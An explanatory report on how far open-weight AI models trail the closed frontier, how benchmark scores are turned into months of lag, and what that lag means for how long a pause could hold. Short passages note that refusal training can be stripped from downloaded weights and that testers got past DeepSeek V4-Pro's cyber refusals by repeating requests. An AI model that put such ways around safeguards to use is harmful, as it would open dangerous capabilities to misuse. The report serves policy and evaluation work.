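# The lag between leading AI developers and their followers, and how long it would let a pause hold

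## What the lag is and why a pause depends on it

The lag between AI developers is the time between a leading model first reaching some level of capability and a trailing developer's model reaching the same level. Researchers compare the dates on which each side first got a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and usually count the lag in months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that throughout this period the strongest models have belonged to companies that keep them private, and the best models that anyone can download have trailed them by months.

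A leading AI developer that pauses stays ahead only until its followers catch up, so the length of the lag is the obvious first guess at how long a pause could last.

"Frontier" here means the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can test only released models, so they chart the public frontier, and a laboratory may have a better model in-house. A follower is any developer whose best model trails the frontier.

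### Leaders and followers in late 2026

Three American companies share the lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Which of the three is ahead depends on the test, so it makes more sense to speak of a leading group than of a leader. Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65, on the Intelligence Index, a composite published by the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). It leads only at its maximum-effort setting. One setting lower, the leaders are all tied at 62 (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). On Arena, a site where users vote blind between two models' answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the last week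 of November and Fable 5.2 came eighth (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). The order can also change with the subject. In the previous round of releases, OpenAI's model was ahead on mathematics and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was ahead on programming (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The best-known followers publish their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable models, and in early December 2026 the highest-scoring was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The highest-scoring American one was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65.4, above the previous generation of closed models (GPT-5.5 at 55.3, Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8) and well below the newer ones (GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, Claude Opus 5.5 at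 85.3). Amazon was testing its own model, but outside measurements also place the followers roughly between two closed generations.

Some followers keep their models closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max, which it sells only through its own service. Which companies lead and which follow can also change. Google trailed for much of 2026, but in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described its Gemini line as closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

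### What open-weight release means

Training an AI model sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or those of a cloud partner, and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, after which anyone can download, run and modify the model.

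Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. It opened the model to customers of its own service on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, on 4 November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows use, modification and redistribution, but a company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year has to sign a separate agreement. Not everyone who can download the model can run it, because it has about 2.8 trillion parameters and a model of that size needs very powerful hardware, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes.

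Users benefit from having their own copy of the model. They can run it on private machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a narrow task, and rely on it staying the same, because the developer cannot alter or retire it.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, patch a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public. Copies circulate, people run them on systems nobody monitors, and a user with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, sometimes refused the cyber tasks AISI's testers gave it, but they got past the refusals simply by asking again.

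A developer can still act before release. Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of Kimi's training, and it reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems on a hard hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Omitting skills from training is probably harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, but anyone who downloads the model and has the right data can always train it further.

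Developers who agree to a pause can withhold their next model, but they cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the capabilities of those models remain available during the pause.

### Months and points

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 passed score thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass, so the lag at those thresholds was about 4.3 months. Raschka, who used a single composite score, also puts the lag at 130 days.

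On a chart with the date along the bottom and the score up the side, the best closed score so far rises in steps, one for each record-breaking release. The best open-weight score also rises in steps, lower and further to the right. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at a given score, and the score gap is the vertical distance between them on a given day.

A follower's lag in time may not be proportional to its gap in score. Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on one scale. Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind at 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. Ergo was 45 points behind at 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before. So Ergo's score gap was about one and a half times Kimi's, but its lag was nearly twice as long. The lag changes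 in steps because it always runs back to the date of a particular closed release. A few more points might have matched Ergo to a later model and taken weeks off its lag.

The lag also grows as time passes, whereas the score gap changes only when somebody releases a better model. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No open-weight developer released a better model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days.

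The length of the lag also depends on which end date is used. Counted to 23 October, when Moonshot's customers could first use Kimi, the lag was 52 days rather than 64. Someone worried about what strangers will do with the model should use the November date, when strangers got it. The October date, or whatever earlier date Moonshot first had the model working in-house, is better for judging how soon a rival company can catch up.

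Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured the lag in both time and benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed by four months on average, or 8 ECI points, which works out to about two points a month. If the closed developers had been gaining four points a month, a follower still four months behind would have trailed by 16 points. A widening score gap alone is therefore poor evidence that followers are falling further behind in time.

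### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model now matches. On 20 January 2025 it was 4.3 months, because the best open-weight model then matched o1-preview, which was released on 12 September 2024. The forward-looking lag is how long followers will need to match a closed model that is new today. For o1-preview at its release, this turned out to be the same 4.3-month interval, but nobody knew that in September 2024. The only lag anyone could measure that month was the time since the release of an older closed model that open models had already matched, which is a different interval.

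Planning a pause requires the forward-looking figure for the lag. If the leading developers stopped at the level of Fable 5.2, that figure would be how long others took to reach the same level. As of early December 2026, no open-weight model has reached it.

Dating each interval by the follower's release avoids understating recent lags, because every interval then has an end, and long ones count alongside short ones. Dating completed intervals by the leader's release instead makes recent lags look short whatever the truth is, because slower cases have no end date yet and drop out. By early December 2026, for example, an open-weight follower could have matched a closed model from September only if it did so in about three months or less.

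Extending a trend line is not much better. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to it that reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, whose company Doubleword published the piece in June, did not believe this forecast. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. For 3 December, Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind on a related Artificial Analysis index.

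### Pauses, slowdowns and withheld releases

A pause is a halt to training more capable models. The laboratory can still sell and study its existing models, but its best model stops improving. In a slowdown, the laboratory keeps training at a reduced pace, so improvements are smaller or further apart. A laboratory that withholds a release has finished a better model but keeps it from the public, so its internal models keep improving while its public ones do not.

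Outsiders cannot tell a pause from a withheld release by looking at benchmark scores, because no new model appears in either case. During a pause, followers gain on the laboratory itself, but while it withholds a release they gain only on its public models, and the unreleased part of its lead may be growing.

Leading developers have unreleased models that public benchmark tables do not include. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement in December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached scores in private earlier than his figures show. Followers' private models can also be more capable than their public ones. For example, Moonshot's unrestricted version of Kimi was better at hacking than the version it published.

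Limited release falls between publishing and withholding. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available by application to organisations doing beneficial work in those fields. OpenAI likewise sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. The public gets most of these models' capabilities but not some of the most dangerous ones, and a lag estimated from general benchmarks will miss that difference.

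### The lag as a budget of time

If the leader stops training at some level while others continue, it stays ahead until one of them reaches that level. It can use that time for whatever the pause was for, such as testing its models or waiting for governments to write rules. After that, a developer that never agreed to stop has caught up and can go further. The lag therefore seems to set how long a pause can hold. On a simple reading, if OpenAI had stopped for good at o1-preview, it would have had 130 days before DeepSeek caught up.

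AISI applies similar reasoning to defence. Defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before a model without safeguards has similar hacking skills. In mid-2026, AISI estimated this window at 4 to 7 months.

A lag measured while every developer is still working does not settle how quickly followers would catch up during a pause. During DeepSeek's 130-day lag, OpenAI was still working and still selling the model DeepSeek was trying to match. If followers move quickly partly because they can learn from the leader's products, they might slow down once new products stop coming. But they might not, since the models they still have to match are already on sale.

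How long a pause can hold also depends on who else stops. Moonshot's lag of about three months is relevant if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all pause together. If Anthropic had paused alone after releasing Fable 5.2, competitors would have caught up almost immediately, unless it had made much more progress that it hadn't released. Google released its next flagship one day later and OpenAI released its own eight days later, and the three models score level on the Intelligence Index at matching settings.

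The time available for a pause also differs by capability. Epoch AI's four-month estimate, from May 2026, is for general capability. In October it put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. Some of the gap between the two estimates may be change over time, since they have different dates. But if it holds, a pause meant to keep advanced hacking ability out of general circulation has a couple of months more than the four-month estimate suggests.

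## How benchmark scores are turned into months of lag

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, so to turn them into months of lag, an analyst has to put models on a common scale, decide when a follower counts as having matched the frontier, and choose a date to count from. These choices can change the estimate by several months, even when the scores are the same.

### Epoch AI's index and the 5% rule

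Epoch AI builds its capabilities index, the ECI, from 41 benchmarks. Different models have been tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch uses the models tested on more than one to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. A model gets a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks.

The calculation uses item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

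σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Models at ECI 140 and 150 should score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, but 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same capability gap between a leader and a follower can therefore produce a much larger difference in scores on one benchmark than on another.

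Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It currently gives a model an ECI only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or the ceiling carry little information about how good a model is.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI up to that day and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the number of days since that earlier date, and Epoch's four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

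Epoch used a bootstrap to decide whether an older frontier model was "not significantly better" than an open-weight model. It redrew its set of benchmark scores at random many times, so that in any one redraw some scores appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's ECI each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch counted the frontier model as not significantly better and the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up. Epoch compared the two models within the same redraw, which matters because an odd draw will often push both scores the same way.

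This rule favors followers. An open-weight model can have the lower ECI in 19 redraws out of 20 and still count as level. The rule most favors models with few scores, because their ECI varies widely between redraws and will sometimes exceed that of a model that is really better. Epoch reports that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's ECI has to be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Requiring it to be higher in 95% of the redraws would presumably give a longer lag still.

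For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.60. The frontier first passed that level 153 days earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with an ECI of 153.45. On point scores, the lag was therefore about five months.

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, which was 1.85 points below Gemini 3 Pro but above GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.00. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 would give a lag of 256 days, or more than eight months. The five-month figure fits the definition of the lag, which counts from when the frontier first reached 151.60, and the frontier passed that score in a single jump with Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 149.9, its lag would have been at least eight months.

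The 5% rule, by contrast, lowers the estimated lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 with an ECI of 153.72. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 in one redraw out of 20, its lag on release day falls to 130 days at most. That is plausible, since Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, 148.44 to 159.28, includes GPT-5.2's score.

### Points into months

Another way to get a lag is to divide the score gap by the rate at which the frontier score rises. Epoch AI estimates a gap of 8 points for the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and a frontier that has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of just under seven months. At 15 points a year, the lag would be a little over six months.

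The headline lag of four months does not fit the 8-point score gap, since gaining 8 points in four months would be 24 points a year, well above the measured trend. The mismatch arises because Epoch uses plain point scores for the score gap and the 5% rule for the time gap. The six-month lag from the stricter rule fits much better, since 8 points in six months is 16 points a year. Epoch's previous study, from October 2025, has the same mismatch. It reported a lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points, which is six months' progress at the current speed.

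Four months is the estimate for when an open-weight model could first pass for an older frontier model, but the typical lag between the two is probably six or seven months.

The conversion also depends on the period. Before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have equaled 16 months. A month of lag now covers more than twice as much progress. The blogger thezvi likewise wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now" about Moonshot's July 2026 model, which he put fewer months behind than its predecessors.

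### CAISI's odds scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, also uses item response theory, but it runs the tests itself and fits its model to individual tasks. Each AI model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

The formula has no slope term, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI (2026) chose this one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts well.

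CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3 to the power of 460/200). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are 1/12.5, so V4 Pro solves it about 7% of the time.

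The same 460-point gap has a different effect on easier tasks. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro will succeed about 42% of the time. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, the formula predicts 89% for V4 Pro, and a casual user might not notice the difference.

Whole benchmarks also show smaller odds ratios than single tasks do, because they mix easy and hard tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, an odds ratio of only about 4.4.

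To convert scores into months of lag, CAISI plots capability against release date and finds the older American model that the follower most resembles. V4 Pro was most like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, the American frontier gained about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or about 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, so at that rate the statistical uncertainty in the lag is only about two weeks either way.

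The choice of tasks matters much more. CAISI weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. In the results it published for V4 Pro, mathematics had three benchmarks and abstract reasoning had only ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-2 counted for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics benchmark and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. A plain average of the nine benchmarks would have made the model look closer to the frontier.

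CAISI has since changed its mix of benchmarks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July study of an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, covers 15 benchmarks in four domains but not ARC-AGI-2. Some of the difference between the lags CAISI estimated in April and July could therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

CAISI's charts also include straight trend lines, which in the July study run through each country's record-setting models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. A lag estimated from trend lines is steadier than one estimated by matching a single model, but it assumes that progress has been even. CAISI compares China with the United States rather than open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons mostly coincide, because the best Chinese models have usually been the best open-weight ones. But CAISI counts Alibaba's closed models as followers, but not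 an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo.

### Timing one benchmark at a time

A simpler method needs no statistical model. The analyst sets thresholds on a single benchmark, typically every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first passes each threshold to when an open-weight model first does. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 is a measurement of this kind.

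Suppose the best closed score on a benchmark is 38%, and in January a new closed model scores 52%. It is the first model to pass 40%, 45% and 50%, so the lag at each of those thresholds is counted from January. In June an open-weight model scores 47%. The lag is therefore five months at both 40% and 45%, and it is still growing at 50%. The analyst should count the two five-month lags as one reading, since the same pair of models produced both. Otherwise one large jump would outweigh several small ones.

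This method only works if somebody has tested all the relevant models. If another open-weight model would have passed 45% in April but nobody ran the benchmark on it, the five-month estimate is two months too long. The usual remedy is to discard any threshold that an untested model would probably have crossed first, so every data point depends on a judgement call.

In return, the analyst can see how the lag varies between skills, which a single index hides. Dborin found two conflicting trends in Artificial Analysis data, which is a good reason to look at both kinds of measure. An index can also cover just one skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI restricted to hacking.

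AISI does something similar by hand, without thresholds. It gives open and closed models the same tasks and looks for the closed model with a comparable success rate. The match depends on the kind of task. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

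### Matching on a published index

The quickest method is to use scores that somebody else has already combined. Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index for hundreds of models, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used it to chart the lag. For an open-weight model released on date D with index score S, he finds T, the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. The lag is D − T. He includes only open-weight models that beat every earlier one, which in June 2026 was 23 out of 324. The newest, GLM-5.2, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

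Raschka's figures of 93 and 177 days come from the same kind of lookup. The method is easy to repeat and check, but it has no equivalent of Epoch's 5% rule, so a single point of noise in a score can change which closed model counts as the match.

The index also changes over time. yaroslavvb applied one version of it to every model, including those from 2023. This keeps the scale consistent, but that version uses today's hard tests, on which the old models all score near the minimum, so their order is partly random. For early 2024, the calculation ranked Solar Mini as the best open-weight model, ahead of several that were clearly stronger, and he removed it by hand.

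Mixing scores from different versions of an index is worse. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had revised its method, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the new version. A chart that combined this score with GLM-5.2's 51 on the older version would wrongly show the best open-weight model getting worse between June and November.

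SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, avoids the problem by comparing models only with others from the same period. It sets the best result of the era on each benchmark to 100, scores the other models relative to that, and averages four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9. This method is fair to old models, but scores from different periods do not form a continuous trend from which a lag in months could be measured.

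### Errors that make followers look closer

Developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into their training data. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, since their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of the choice of benchmarks changing the estimated lag. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, estimated that the model was eight months behind. At least some of that six-month difference must come from DeepSeek choosing which tests to report.

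It is harder to tell how much comes from training towards the tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. V4 Pro's larger drop could be a sign that it was trained for the public test. But PortBench may also be harder and better at telling strong models from middling ones, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, dropped about as far, from 73% to 41%.

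Easy tests hide differences between models because they all score near the top. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. An index that includes many nearly solved benchmarks will therefore understate the lag.

A small computing budget has a similar effect. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write on a task. AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their cyber tests with much larger caps, 50 million tokens in AISI's case, and both older and newer models did substantially better. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI found that newer models gained far more from the extra budget than older ones. In the same tests, no model could finish the 32-step network attack on fewer than 30 million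 tokens. If the strongest models benefit most, a tight cap hides more of the leader's ability than of the follower's.

The effect of this on the lag is unclear. When AISI raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 short tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

A follower's model can also be given too large a token budget. thezvi notes that Kimi K3's published benchmark scores all come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than its competitors used on similar tests. CAISI gives each model the same budget, measured in weighted tokens. Each output token counts as 1, each distinct input token counts as 0.23, and every input token adds another 0.02 each time the model reads it. A model that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 5 million, of which 400,000 are distinct, uses 292,000 of the 1 million weighted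 tokens allowed on PortBench.

Finally, none of these methods can count unreleased models, so they all tend to understate the lag behind what the leading laboratories have in-house.

### Errors that make followers look further behind

Whoever hosts an open-weight model can lower its scores by using the wrong settings or compressing it too much. Testers with private benchmarks have a reason to avoid a Chinese developer's own service, because the questions could leak, so they tend to rely on other hosts. Bad hosting would therefore lower scores most on private benchmarks, where followers already look weakest. It could explain some of the difference between private and public results, although nobody has shown how much.

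CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on cloud servers that it controls, rather than through outside hosts. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Both tests consist of self-contained questions, so the check might miss a fault that appears only when a model works on a task for hours.

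The way a model is hosted sometimes limits which tests can be run on it. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses only a selection of tests. Its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for the answer in a set format. The prompt doesn't make the model better at mathematics, but near the top of the scale the lower score would be enough to match the model with an older competitor. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. If the underestimate is slight, this error is probably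 smaller than the ones that favour followers.

Refusals also complicate cyber testing. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do, but the public gets the version with safeguards. Members of the public can also strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, which CAISI did not do. CAISI's comparison is therefore suited to judging which laboratory is ahead, but it tends to overstate the gap between what a member of the public can do with a public closed model and with a downloaded one.

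### Lucky scores

Benchmark scores contain some luck, so picking the first model to reach a given score will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose a model's true ability on a test is 48% and its measured score varies around this with a standard deviation of three points. It has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. If ten such models take the test, the chance that at least one scores 50% or more is about 95%.

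The effect on the lag depends on which side gets more attempts. Many benchmark owners test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the closed side is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. When it does, the measured lag is too long. On an index that covers hundreds of open-weight models, luck can favour the followers instead, as it did with Solar Mini. Epoch's redraws give some protection, because a model that holds its place through one or two lucky scores will lose it in many of the redraws. The threshold method and the index lookup have no such check.

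## The lag from GPT-4 to DeepSeek's releases of 2025

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. One of its examples was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released that July. According to TIME, Meta took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The estimate was out of date within three months. With a lag of a year, open-weight developers would have matched o1-preview in about September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on Epoch's own index, the ECI, in January, little more than four months after o1-preview's release.

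### A year behind, or a month

Epoch AI later estimated that the same Llama model was much closer to the frontier. Its October 2025 study rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama came out, which Anthropic had released only 33 days earlier.

Both results can be true because the frontier had hardly moved. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later, has 130.0. SemiAnalysis attributes this to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 by about three points, which put it ahead of most models the closed developers had released since GPT-4.

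Lags from 2023 and early 2024 are a poor guide to later ones because the frontier barely moved while followers were trying to catch up. It then rose by almost 13 points in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1.

TIME's article looked ahead to Llama 4, Meta's next generation, but by the time Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, DeepSeek had overtaken Meta among open-weight developers. Maverick had an ECI of 133.1, the same as a model DeepSeek had released the previous December and almost seven points below DeepSeek's R1.

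### DeepSeek's four models

DeepSeek released the four models below in less than a year. The scores and compute estimates come from Epoch AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The lag is the time from the release of the first closed model with at least the same ECI to the release of the DeepSeek model.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | First closed model at that level | Lag |
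|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | o1-preview (September 2024) | 105 days (3.4 months) |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | o1 (December 2024) | 34 days (1.1 months) |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | o1 (December 2024) | 162 days (5.3 months) |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | o3 (April 2025) | 229 days (7.5 months) |

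V3 is the hardest of the four to place. It had no reasoning training, so o1-preview is an odd model to compare it with. The table uses o1-preview only because the frontier jumped past V3's level on the day OpenAI released it. SemiAnalysis used four benchmarks from before reasoning models and found that V3 had matched GPT-4o, then seven and a half months old, with 94.1 points against 95.5. yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index and matched V3 to Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months old. That is the widest gap in his series and almost three times the lag on the ECI.

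R1's ECI falls between o1-preview's (136.0) and o1's (142.8). o1 was the first model to reach R1's level, so the table gives a lag of 34 days, counted from Epoch's date for o1, 17 December. Counting from 5 December, when OpenAI first published o1, gives 46 days. But the only OpenAI reasoning models R1 had overtaken were those from September, which were 130 days old when R1 came out.

R1-0528, an update to R1 named after its release date, came within a point of o1. SemiAnalysis, using a set of harder benchmarks, had put the original R1 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. It counts R1-0528 as closing this gap, 8.5 months after OpenAI opened it. But OpenAI had released o3 six weeks before R1-0528, and o3 was five ECI points ahead.

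V3.2's ECI of 146.5 was slightly below o3's 147.3. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. V3.2's lag is over 11 months if counted from that announcement, although the announced model may have differed from the released one. When V3.2 came out in December, it raised the open-weight record by less than a point, from the 145.8 set by Alibaba's July update of Qwen3.

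### What the training costs cover

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and whatever DeepSeek spent on owning a computing cluster rather than renting one.

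DeepSeek later published a cost of $294,000 for R1. This covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. A company starting from nothing would first have needed a model as good as V3 and people who knew how to build one.

V3 was still cheap to train for its quality. By Epoch's estimates, Meta used more than 11 times as much compute on Llama 3.1 405B, which scored four points lower. Anthropic used about eight times as much on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. At DeepSeek's price per operation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $46 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

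An eightfold saving matters for a pause because it lets more companies afford to follow. However, some of the saving was probably due to timing, because DeepSeek trained V3 months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the compute needed for a given level of capability falls every year.

### January 2025

Investors took R1 to mean that the American lead was worth much less than they had thought. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most leading laboratories use, lost 17% of its value in one day (*Anthropic CEO*, an article on Hugging Face, 2025). In Washington, people argued about export controls, the American rules that limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to get more out of the chips they had.

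Amodei disagreed in an essay published that week, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier in some respects, but he thought many claims of a threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek's model was close to American models "7-10 months older". He added that it did cost less, but by nowhere near the ratios people had suggested.

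PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* makes clear that Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months was about V3, though most of the excitement was about R1. Seven to ten months before V3's release is late February to late May 2024. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the two models that yaroslavvb and SemiAnalysis later matched V3 to, both came out in that window. V3 also beat the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then just over six months old, by 133.1 to 130.0 on the ECI. Their margins of error overlap, so Amodei's estimate was fair or slightly too long.

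Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since his company competes with it and his essay argued for stricter export controls, but his estimate has held up well against independent data. However, it described the older kind of model. Anyone deciding in January 2025 how long a pause could last needed to know how quickly followers could copy reasoning, and DeepSeek had just done that in about four months.

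### Why R1 came so close

OpenAI's o1 models were the first to get most of their improvement from a new kind of training. The developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long attempts, and reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. Epoch AI found that o1 was 20 percentage points ahead of Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, on a test of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, and 29 points ahead on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. Microsoft had released Phi-4 in December 2024, so open models were still this far behind o1 about five weeks before R1.

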